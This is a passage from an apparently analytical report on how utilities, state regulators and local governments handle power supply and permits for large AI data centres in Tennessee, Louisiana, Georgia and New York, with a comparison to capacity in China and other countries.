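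Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 xAI had asked for another 150 MW and MLGW was still reviewing the request. In early 2026 TVA's board authorised up to 150 MW of additional firm power for xAI, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. The authorisation was probably for the same request.

President Trump dismissed several TVA directors in 2025, which left the nine-seat board without a quorum for most of the year. The Senate confirmed four new members that December. The lack of a quorum may have delayed xAI's second supply, though MLGW also had to finish its own review. The board approved the extra power at the same meeting where it voted to keep two large coal plants open. TVA's chief executive, Don Moul, spoke of the Trump administration's aim of "unleashing American energy dominance".

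The two votes cover 300 MW, less than a fifth of what Colossus 2 alone could draw. xAI has planned to run that site largely on its own gas turbines, which need air permits but not TVA's consent. TVA now has a large-load tariff for other customers, so its board no longer has to work out every condition from scratch.

### Entergy's first gas plants for Meta

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, in north-east Louisiana, needed far more power than Entergy Louisiana, the local investor-owned utility, could spare. In October 2024 Entergy asked the state's five elected commissioners to approve three gas plants and a long transmission line. The plants would supply 2,262 MW and cost $3.2 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). That is about $1,400 per kilowatt, just over half the $2,500 assumed earlier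 for large gas plants.

Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) describes a thorough investigation. The commission's staff and the other parties sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information, and a three-day hearing in July 2025 produced about 100 exhibits. But Entergy had agreed terms with the staff two weeks before the hearing, and Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association joined the settlement four days before it began. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists did not sign, and industrial customers also objected.

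Normally an administrative law judge would have weighed the evidence and recommended a decision. Entergy and the other signatories asked the commission to use Rule 57, which lets it take a case away from the judge. The commission did so on 20 August and approved the settlement by four votes to one. News From The States (2025) reports that the vote was originally expected in October.

Commissioner Foster Campbell, who proposed approval, called the project a chance to bring jobs to one of the poorest parts of the state. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025) record that he also found it reassuring that such different organisations supported the settlement. The Lens reported that Davante Lewis, who voted against approval, asked why Entergy had not sought competing bids to find out whether its plants were the cheapest option. Louisiana's rules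 usually require bids, but the settlement exempted Entergy because Meta was in a hurry.

Entergy told commissioners that household bills would rise by a dollar. It also argued that other customers would benefit because Meta would help pay off past storm costs, according to BIZ Magazine.

### What the settlement protects

Meta pays for the substations on its land and the lines that connect them to the grid, so those costs never enter other customers' rates. But the three plants and a 60-mile transmission line count as resources for all of Entergy's customers, and Entergy can recover their cost through its general rates. Meta's payments are supposed to offset that cost. Entergy will hold some of those payments in reserve and release them over time. If the reserve runs out and Entergy earns less than its allowed return, it may ask the commission to let it collect the difference from customers.

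If Meta leaves early, it owes a termination fee, and Entergy must ask the commission how to use the money. Entergy must also get as much value as it can from the spare capacity. A guarantee from Meta itself matters because the customer is a subsidiary, Laidley.

The settlement also covers what happens after the contract ends. Entergy's long-term plan already assumed it would need four other gas plants between 2041 and 2044. If Meta left around then, the three plants serving it could replace some of those. This is a reasonable answer to the stranded cost problem if the forecast of demand nearly twenty years ahead is right. Entergy must revisit the question in its regular planning.

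The weakest part of the settlement concerns the contract between Entergy and Meta. Entergy submitted the contract to show that the plants were needed but did not ask the commission to approve it, and the staff said they were not recommending approval. The commission can still investigate whether Entergy manages the contract prudently, but under the settlement this can't undermine Entergy's right to recover prudent construction costs. If the contract protects customers poorly, the commission has already given up its best means of making Entergy bear the loss.

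*Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants is already over its original budget. The commission will review the final cost, and Entergy can charge customers only for what it spent prudently. But that would probably include higher prices for turbines and labour, since Entergy doesn't control them.

### Seven more plants in eight months

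In December 2025 the commission turned the exception it had made for Meta into a general rule, again by four votes to one. The rule, called the Lightning Directive, followed an executive order by Governor Jeff Landry. It lets utilities skip competitive bidding for some large projects and sets an eight-month target for decisions. According to Yahoo! Finance's *Louisiana creates fast track to approve power plants for data centers*, the large customer must pay half the cost of the new plants, which could leave other customers to pay the rest.

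Entergy used the rule in March 2026, when it applied to build seven more gas plants with about 5,200 MW of capacity for a second Meta campus next to the first. A lawyer for opponents put the cost of the infrastructure at more than $13 billion. That is about $2,500 per kilowatt, much more than the first three plants were supposed to cost per kilowatt. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *PSC sets process in motion to benefit monopoly utilities and Big Tech* puts the cost at over $22 billion, which may include other costs.

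In April the Louisiana Public Service Commission scheduled its decision for 16 December 2026 and told the judge to collect the evidence but not to recommend a result. According to the transcript, *LPSC B&E Open Session* (2026), Alaina DiLaura of the Alliance argued that a 1,200-page application needed more time and an independent opinion. Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan replied that "only in government is eight months rushed", and said that the legislature settles important questions in 60 to 90 days.

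Entergy's Larry Hand said the vote decided only the timetable, and that the company still had to prove that it qualified for the fast track and that the plants were justified. Lewis objected that nobody could yet know whether the judge's advice would be needed. The commissioners already had a settlement to consider when they skipped that advice in the first case, but opponents had only just joined the second.

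The commission also hired an outside law firm, Fishman Haygood, for up to $998,000, less than 0.01% of the $13 billion. At the same meeting, the chairman proposed a directive requiring groups that take part in its cases to disclose their funding, including the share from outside Louisiana. Supporters called this transparency, but it also adds to the work of opponents who already have less time.

Several groups then went to court. A lawsuit filed on 9 November challenges the Lightning Directive (WBRZ, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Louisiana PSC fast-track rule for AI data centers*). Some of the plaintiffs own land that Entergy wants for Meta's power lines and say the company is threatening to force a sale (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines*). In December, opponents asked a judge to stop the vote on the seven plants, arguing that the commission had adopted the directive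 without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). If the court strikes down the rule, Entergy may have to seek bids after all.

### How Georgia's staff got better terms

Regulators can also change a deal without rejecting it, as the staff of Georgia's commission did with the OpenAI contract. Under the commission's 2025 rules, a staff objection would have prevented automatic approval.

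Georgia Power could not know how long a dispute would last, and OpenAI wanted its first power in 2028. An objection would also have sent the contract to elected commissioners shortly before an election in which power bills were a major issue.

Kann and Swartz note that the contract was the seventh approved under the rules, so the staff had some experience of what Georgia Power would accept. The staff mainly won promises to other customers. The contract is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI gave up anything.

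Louisiana's commission staff had leverage in 2025 because Entergy needed the commission's approval before it could count on recovering the cost of its plants. Entergy accepted more protections than it had first offered. TVA's board had less leverage because Colossus was already running and TVA believed it had to serve the site.

### Who gets to see the contract

Utilities and AI companies want contracts kept secret for two main reasons. Rivals could learn how fast a company plans to grow, and suppliers could charge a utility more if they knew how urgently it needed their equipment. Entergy told the Louisiana commission that disclosure would put both the company and its customers at "substantial risk of harm". Opponents' lawyers and experts can usually read the documents if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

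Even under that arrangement, ten of the roughly 60 people working on the Louisiana application could not see the confidential evidence, according to Susan Stevens Miller, a lawyer for the opponents. Eight of the ten worked for her clients, the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The groups' lawyers could read Entergy's figures but could not discuss them with their clients.

A bigger dispute concerned evidence that only Meta had. In July 2026 the judge ordered Meta to produce its analysis of how many permanent jobs the campus would create and how much power it would need. The opponents had asked for five kinds of information, and the judge allowed two. Days later Meta announced plans to double the campus, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Transparency Win* (2026).

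The commission voted three to one to cancel the order on 12 August, with Campbell absent. McEwen (2026), in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*, calls the judge independent, but the commissioners have the final say on the judge's rulings. According to the meeting transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2026), Coussan argued that news reports and earlier testimony already showed the economic benefits. When Commissioner Mike Francis suggested asking the state's economic development department, Miller replied that it didn't have the figures either, and that the commissioners could rely only on evidence in the case. Lewis wanted to question Meta's lawyer, who was in the room but declined to come forward.

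Miller had the better argument on both the jobs figures and the forecast of Meta's demand. Her clients accepted that construction was creating many jobs, but they wanted to know how many would remain afterwards, because Entergy's claim that the project served the public depended on economic development. The demand forecast matters even more, because without it nobody outside the company can properly check whether the site needs seven plants or four. The judge could have protected both sets of figures with the usual confidentiality agreement.

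The case for secrecy is also much weaker for exit fees and minimum bills, which AEP Ohio already publishes, than for a year-by-year schedule of Meta's demand.

### Approval by staff or by deadline

Georgia's 30-day review gives developers a quick answer and relies on staff who understand the contracts better than most commissioners do. The commission also debated the general rules in public. But under this process, the OpenAI contract took effect without a vote by any elected commissioner. Contracts are approved by default when the deadline passes, so a utility also has an incentive to submit several at once, when the staff may not have time to examine them all.

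Louisiana's deadline doesn't itself approve anything, but it gives opponents less time and leaves commissioners without a recommendation from the person who heard the evidence. Whether the deadline is worth these drawbacks depends on how much delay would cost. The seven plants could reliably supply about 4 GW at PJM's 78 per cent rating for gas. If Meta had already paid for the land and buildings to use all that power but had not ordered servers, each month's delay would cost it about $230 million. The actual loss would be much smaller because most of the campus would not exist yet.

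A longer review that cut the $13 billion cost by 2 per cent would save $260 million. That could easily exceed the cost of an extra month's delay, though the developer would bear that cost and share the savings with other customers. The developer's case for a quick decision is stronger if Entergy would lose its place in a turbine maker's queue, because a month's delay in approval could then delay delivery by much longer.

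### Utilities earn more when they build more

An investor-owned utility earns a return on what it builds, but usually not on power it buys. If shareholders put up half of the $13 billion and the commission allowed them a 10 per cent return, Entergy would earn about $650 million in the first full year. If another company won a competitive bid to build the plants, most of that profit would go elsewhere.

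The 2025 settlement excused Entergy from seeking bids and waived a rule against considering only plants that the utility would build or own itself. Entergy may well have been the cheapest and fastest builder, but the main reason to worry about skipping bids is that the commissioners had to judge this mostly from Entergy's own evidence.

Utilities reply that they have to serve the customers who come to them, and that bidding could take many months. A utility-owned plant also stays under the commission's control and serves other customers after the data centre has gone. These points are fair, but they don't explain why a utility couldn't at least ask other companies for prices while commission staff review its own plan.

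Publicly owned utilities have no shareholders, so this incentive is weaker for them. But their managers may still want growth, and the city officials who appoint a utility's board often want the jobs and tax revenue that a data centre could bring.

Regulators also depend on utilities for information, and utilities sometimes help write regulators' motions. In *Tracked changes*, Hawkins (2026) found that Hand, Entergy's vice president for regulatory affairs, had written or suggested changes to Louisiana commissioners' motions on two occasions. Lawyers often draft proposed orders for judges, so the practice isn't corrupt in itself. The difference is that lawyers normally file their drafts openly, so the other side can answer them.

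### What the Georgia elections changed

Republicans had held all five seats on Georgia's utility commission since 2006, according to *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026). In November 2025, voters angry about their power bills replaced two of the commissioners with Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson. That December, before the two took office, the commission authorised the 9,900 MW of new capacity that Georgia Power wanted, largely for data centres.

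The two Democrats on the five-member commission could ask for more scrutiny of the OpenAI contract but could not outvote their colleagues. On 3 November 2026, Hubbard kept his seat and Shelia Edwards won another (Swartz, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*, 2026). Democrats will hold three of the five seats from January 2027 (Fortune, *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator*, 2026). Edwards replaces Tricia Pridemore, a Republican who left to run for Congress and, Sanders reports, now works for a company that builds data centres.

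The new majority plans to challenge Georgia Power's expansion of gas power, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power's data center gas*. Earlier commissioners' decisions will be hard to undo because Georgia Power has signed contracts and started spending money based on them, and the rules don't let the commission raise a data centre's minimum bill later. Cancelling plants could also cost households part of their promised $15 discount, which is tied to the new capacity.

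The majority has much more control over what comes next. It can require a public vote on each large contract, ask for more of the terms to be published, examine overruns on the plants under construction, and refuse new plants that Georgia Power proposes. Georgia Power's base rates are frozen until its next rate case in 2028, when the commission will decide how much of the data centres' revenue goes towards lowering household bills.

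In Louisiana too, a major decision may come just before the commission's membership changes. Campbell and the chairman, Eric Skrmetta, who both voted for the eight-month timetable, reach their term limits at the end of 2026. Unless the court intervenes, they will vote on Entergy's seven plants about two weeks before they leave.

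## Local permission, opposition and moratoria

A state commission can approve the power plants and rates for a data centre, but a city, town or county usually decides whether it can be built on a particular site. Local officials can therefore stop a project after a utility has agreed to supply it. Developers who use a private power plant still have to deal with local opposition, as Latitude Media's *Are creative power deals actually speeding up development?* points out.

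### What a city or county can refuse

A developer who wants to build on farmland usually has to get it rezoned first. Rezoning changes local law, so elected local officials vote on it, and courts generally give them wide discretion. In some states, residents can then force a referendum on the decision by collecting signatures.

Some zoning rules allow data centres only case by case, with a special-use permit. The board has to judge the application against criteria in the local code, so it needs evidence to refuse. But it can attach conditions, such as a maximum building height or a minimum distance from houses, and strict conditions can leave too little room for the planned campus.

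A developer whose site is outside a city may ask the city to annex the land, often to get water and sewer service, but the council can refuse. A water utility may also decline to reserve as much water as the site needs, though this is less of an obstacle for sites with closed-loop cooling, which use less water.

Refusing a tax abatement, which is a temporary cut in property tax, can send the developer to the next county, even though it doesn't forbid the project. At a tax rate of 1 per cent of market value, a $30 billion site would owe $300 million in its first year, about three-quarters of the $394 million it would pay for a year of cheap grid power.

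Noise limits can restrict a site after it opens. Decibels are logarithmic, so doubling the number of identical fans adds about 3 decibels. If noise at a campus boundary is 52 decibels and the limit is 55, the owner can double the cooling equipment once. A second doubling would raise the noise to about 58 decibels, so the owner would have to buy quieter equipment or stop expanding, even if the utility had promised more power.

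Local powers differ from state to state. An Illinois judge who dismissed a data centre lawsuit in November 2026 listed zoning, public health and building safety among the powers of the Sangamon County Board (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses county’s first data center lawsuit*). Texas counties have far less control over land outside city limits. Angelina County's chief official, Keith Wright, told residents who opposed a data centre that "the Texas legislators have consciously limited what we can do" (FOX 4, *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*). Even there, developers can't assume that approval is automatic. A Hood County judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking automatic approval for two projects (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

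### A defeat in Tucson and a settlement in Michigan

In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure asked Tucson, Arizona, to annex 290 acres of desert for a data centre campus called Project Blue, which would have given the site access to city water. The county had already voted three to two to sell and rezone the land, and the local electric utility wanted the project as a customer. Residents objected to the large amount of water it would use in a desert, its possible effect on power bills, and the confidentiality agreements that had kept its details from them. On 6 August the city council unanimously rejected the plan.

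Opponents had blocked the project's use of city water, the part the city controlled, but Beale continued outside the city with a closed-loop, air-cooled design that didn't need that water for cooling. In December, Arizona's utility commission approved a contract to supply the data centre with 286 MW.

Related Digital wanted to build a 1.4 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI on farmland in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Residents worried about noise, wells, electricity bills and the loss of farmland. In September 2025 the township board voted four to one against rezoning the land. The developer and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Michigan law limits a local government's power to ban a land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it.

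The board settled in October rather than pay for a long case it might lose. Related Digital accepted closed-loop cooling and a 55-decibel limit at the property line. It also agreed to pay about $14 million towards fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. Construction soon began on what Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) describes as a $16 billion project.

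The payment is less than 0.1 per cent of that price. A township with a few thousand residents had little bargaining power once it faced a lawsuit, and it might have got more by negotiating before it voted. The limits on noise and water are probably worth more to the neighbours than the money, if someone enforces them.

### How many projects opposition has stopped

Mills reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the research firm 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives a count by the data firm Heatmap Pro that includes only cancellations.

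| Count | Period | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs: cancelled or significantly delayed | January to October 2026 | 86, of which 76 linked to opposition | Not given |
| Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed by opposition | All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed by opposition | January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
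| Heatmap Pro: cancelled after opposition | All of 2025 | At least 25 | At least 4.7 GW |

The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Its total for three months is almost the same as Goldman's for more than nine months. Opposition barely faded after March, so the two must define a delay differently. The difference is hard to check because Data Center Watch publishes only the totals for free and sells its project-level data.

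Most of the affected projects are well below a gigawatt. The cancelled projects in Heatmap Pro's data average about 190 MW. The projects in Data Center Watch's 2026 count average $1.7 billion, which would pay for less than 60 MW at $30 billion per gigawatt, or perhaps 170 MW if the project prices exclude servers.

All these counts treat a project that moves elsewhere as lost. If a developer applies in four counties and one refuses, the tracker records a blocked data centre, even though the country may end up with just as many. Project Blue could count as blocked in August and under way in December. Developers may also blame local opposition when they have failed to find a tenant. Uptime Institute expected half of the proposed sites above 100 MW to fall through for one reason or another.

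The counts can also be too low. They can't include projects that developers dropped before announcing them, or never proposed because of a county's reputation, and they may omit approved projects that had to shrink. Nobody has published data on where blocked projects went, so there is no good estimate of how much computing capacity opposition has prevented rather than moved elsewhere.

Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the following quarter. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November 2026. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

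Those 41 places are a poor sample of the country, since data centres mostly reach the ballot where people are already angry about them. But *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Four of its cities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, which would rule out any site as large as frontier AI companies want.

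### New York's moratorium

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium on large data centres. Under Executive Order 62, the state's environmental department stopped reviewing most permit applications for new or expanded data centres that could use 50 MW or more, unless the application was complete by that date. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) explains that sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. The research exemption includes quantum computing sites and Empire AI, a university computing consortium, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

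Hochul has said the pause should last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. The pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to New York's grid, more than 8 GW of it in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Many of those requests are presumably speculative, as in other states. The order pauses state environmental permits but doesn't stop the grid operator from studying the requests, so a developer can use the time to get through the queue. But a gigawatt site will almost certainly need a state air permit for its backup generators, and it can't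 get one until the pause ends.

The order is narrower than a bill the legislature had passed. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, Hodgson Russ expected Hochul to veto the bill by the end of the year.

Local boards in New York keep their own powers while the state order is in force. In Orangetown, north of New York City, the company DataBank wants to add 15 MW to a data centre. The expanded site would still be under 50 MW, so the state order doesn't apply, as DataBank's lawyer pointed out. The town's planning board voted unanimously for a deeper environmental review anyway, according to the Rockland County Business Journal.

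Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. By July, legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The Texas audit, ordered three weeks after Hochul's pause, applies to grid connections rather than environmental permits. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit* (2026) describes the two orders, one from a Republican and one from a Democrat, as part of the same shift away from using incentives to attract data centres.

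### Local moratoria in court

At least a hundred communities have adopted moratoria, according to a tracker cited in Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. Most are meant to last months or a year while officials write permanent rules. Developers have started to challenge them, usually with some mix of four arguments:

- The local government had no authority to impose a moratorium.
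- The developer had already spent so much in good faith, or received such firm approval, that it had a vested right to build.
- The moratorium took the value of the developer's property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids.
- It denied the developer due process, or equal protection by singling out data centres.

In May 2026, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, outside Dallas, voted for a one-year moratorium on data centres after hours of hostile testimony, citing water supplies and quality of life (Insurance Journal, *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke*, 2026). The developer RCM Hill was planning a 1,235 MW campus there called Project Aquila (*Moratorium Lawsuits, Water Scrutiny, And Local Pushback*, 2026). RCM Hill sued in federal court for $100 million, partly on the ground that the county had taken its property (K&L Gates, *Machines Fight Back*,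 2026).

That sum is more than $2,500 for every resident of the county. The commissioners repealed the moratorium about a week after RCM Hill filed its suit, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the moratorium was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. The county now has a checklist for large developments instead. Other small counties will have noticed how much a legal challenge could cost them.

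A California court struck down Imperial County's emergency moratorium because the county hadn't shown a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, reports that the county is drafting a new moratorium and that the data centre at issue still needs an environmental review. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney, who is the county's own lawyer, declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, which put a $5 billion project back on course for a vote, according to Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*.

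Chatham County, North Carolina, faces a vested-rights claim from ECO TIP West. The company had planned a 750 MW data centre on land already zoned for heavy industry, and says it had invested $11 million before the county adopted a 12-month moratorium, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The zoning makes this claim more sympathetic than most. Whether $11 million is enough to establish a vested right depends on what the county had approved when the company spent it.

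The constitutional claims look weaker. Vorys notes that a temporary restriction isn't automatically a taking, though courts will consider how long it lasts. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe as a taking. On equal protection, a county normally needs only a rational reason to treat one type of business differently, and few businesses other than data centres use as much electricity as a city. According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one developer's suit partly because the developer was inconsistent about which property right it was asserting, but it may file again.

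A county therefore has a fair chance of winning in court if it has clear authority under state law, keeps its moratorium short, records its reasons in writing and can afford the case.

### The proposed federal moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a national moratorium bill on 25 March 2026. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would cover any data centre used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or very power-hungry server racks, whatever it is used for. Construction and upgrades could neither start nor "proceed", so work on half-built campuses would also have to stop.

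The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met seven conditions and expressly ended it. Two conditions concern AI itself. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the gains from AI and be protected from losing their jobs to it. The other five concern data centres, which could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Data centres would also have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

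Some of these conditions could take Congress many years to meet. It is hard to imagine a law that could ensure no gigawatt site ever harmed the environment. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

The bill also bans exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. Without that ban, companies could respond to the moratorium by building abroad.

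Support has grown since the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 17 November several House Democrats called for the bill to pass, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The week before, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had urged his own party to adopt a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quotes the economist Matt Hasan, who thinks Hawley has identified a real problem but calls a national halt "a blunt and economically costly response". Hasan also distinguishes politicians who want developers to cover their own costs from the much smaller group prepared to stop construction everywhere. President Trump wants more data centres and could veto the bill, which Congress could then pass only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

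### Objections to data centres and objections to AI

A developer can answer some objections by changing the project. Closed-loop cooling saves water, quieter fans and greater distance reduce noise, and cleaner generators reduce pollution. A good contract can protect other customers from higher bills. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia called for a statewide moratorium in August 2026 after visiting the site of OpenAI's planned campus, Newsweek reports. He proposed exceptions for projects that don't raise bills, pollute or rely on secret agreements.

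None of those changes would satisfy someone who objects to what the chips will do, because a quiet data centre that paid all its own costs could still contribute to the harms they fear. The findings in Sanders's bill are mostly warnings from AI executives and scientists about mass unemployment and human extinction. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, she spoke of surveillance and sexually explicit deepfakes, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

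It is hard to tell how many local opponents object to a data centre's local effects, such as its water use, and how many object to AI itself. Zoning boards are supposed to decide on land use, and a refusal based on dislike of AI would be easier to overturn, so someone who mainly fears losing a job to AI has good reason to talk about water at the hearing. Polls on moratoria don't separate the two motives either. The difference matters to developers because better terms might win over people worried about local effects but not those opposed to AI.

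A local ban is a poor way to act on worries about AI. If the project moves to the next county, the neighbours avoid the noise but the same models still get trained. A national moratorium on new data centres would do more to slow AI, though companies could still use the ones they already have.

### What communities get in return

Tax revenue is the benefit with the best record. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centres supplied from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local revenue in five counties and cities where the industry was well established. The share varied partly because some had more data centres than others. But the state gave up $928 million in one year by exempting data centre equipment from sales tax.

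Tax revenue from servers falls quickly if the owner doesn't replace them. In the earlier example of a $30 billion site taxed at 1 per cent, servers and network equipment account for $200 million of the first year's $300 million. If they lose their value evenly over five years, they bring in only $40 million in the fifth. A council that exempts this equipment therefore forgoes most of the early revenue. A council that taxes it and builds a school expecting the first year's revenue to continue may struggle to pay for the school later.

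Job promises are weaker. The Virginia auditors found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre employed about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors, after a construction phase that could employ 1,500 at its peak. At the same ratio, a gigawatt campus with 4 million square feet of buildings would have about 800 permanent jobs. Those jobs would help a poor rural county, but they amount to one for every $37 million invested. Louisiana's commission exempted Meta from producing its own forecast of permanent jobs.

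Bill credits have little track record so far. Georgia's household discount is the most specific promise, and it hasn't begun. Roads, water mains and fire engines are easier to judge, because residents can see whether they arrive. But they are partly a cost of the project rather than a gift, since a town without a data centre might not need a bigger water main.

New York's order required a state agency to publish guidance by mid-September 2026 on what communities should ask for, including infrastructure, training and help with energy costs. The guidance could help small towns that negotiate one such deal in a generation with companies that negotiate them every month. A town would do even better to put the payments, noise limits and job numbers into a contract with penalties before it votes on the zoning, because the developer has much less reason to agree afterwards.

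## Power for AI outside the United States

A developer facing a moratorium or a long wait for power in the United States can look abroad. Some American researchers fear that much of the industry will move to the Gulf, or that China will overtake the United States because it builds power plants so much faster. The table compares six countries by how much generating capacity they add, who can approve a gigawatt connection, and how long a large project takes. Most of the project times are Carnegie Endowment estimates of the months from project approval to running chips, which exclude the earlier land permits and planning.

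| Country | Capacity added | Who can approve a gigawatt connection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53 GW in 2025 | The local utility, often with a grid operator and regulators | 24 months |
| China | 543 GW in 2025 | State-owned grid companies, on sites that fit government plans | About 20 months to the first working building at one large site |
| UAE | A few gigawatts a year | The government, through utilities it owns | 22 months before the Iran war |
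| Britain | A few gigawatts a year | The national system operator and the owner of the local lines | 34 months |
| Ireland | About 1 GW a year | The national grid operator, under the energy regulator's rules | Dublin largely closed to new sites since 2021 |
| Germany | About 20 GW a year, mostly solar | The company that runs the regional transmission grid | 42 months |

Adding a lot of capacity doesn't guarantee quick connections. Germany adds far more capacity than the UAE, but its grid is congested, and it was the slowest of the ten countries Carnegie compared. The UAE was the fastest, partly because officials there can tell utilities to put AI projects first.

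### China's lead in power

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar, 119 GW of wind and about 93 GW of coal and gas, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). American developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, 51 per cent of it solar, 28 per cent batteries and 14 per cent wind, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

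At PJM's ratings, the Chinese plants would count as about 155 GW of dependable capacity, and the American ones as about 15 GW without the batteries or at most 39 GW with them. PJM's ratings don't really fit China's grid, but by this rough measure China adds four to ten times as much dependable capacity in a year as the United States.

China's installed generating capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, up 10.9 per cent in a year, according to official figures published by Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news service. The average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Some of that drop comes from the growing share of solar panels, which generate nothing at night, but China doesn't appear to be short of power plants.

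The Chinese government also has a programme called East Data, West Compute. It encourages companies to build data centres in western and northern provinces, where land is cheap and wind and solar power are plentiful, and to send data there from the crowded east. This suits training AI models better than answering users' requests, which often need a fast reply. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counted 633 large and very large data centres in China a year into the programme. China can also send electricity east. S&P Global reports that the country has 46 ultra-high-voltage lines and can carry 370 GW between provinces.

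### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

The programme favours places like Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has one of the country's largest AI data centres. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI bought satellite images, counted and measured the cooling units on each roof, and worked out how much heat they could remove. Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat, so the cooling capacity limits how much computing equipment can run inside.

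The method also shows why counts of Chinese data centres can mislead. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but one zone has very few cooling towers, so its buildings probably hold ordinary servers. In the other two zones, Cottier and Bye found four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Moving fans and water vapour suggested that three were running.

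They estimate that the three hold about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, which do as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 in Memphis had the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s in August, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger has about 7 per cent of that capacity, or 3 to 13 per cent across the range. Colossus 2 has grown since August, so the current share is probably lower.

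The fourteenfold gap in computing comes from differences in both power and chip efficiency. Colossus 2's August total ran on 946 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at 170 MW. Colossus 2 therefore used 5.6 times as much power, and it got 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt because its chips are more efficient. A national power shortage doesn't explain the difference in power use, since China added 543 GW in a year and could surely have supplied another 776 MW to its flagship AI company.

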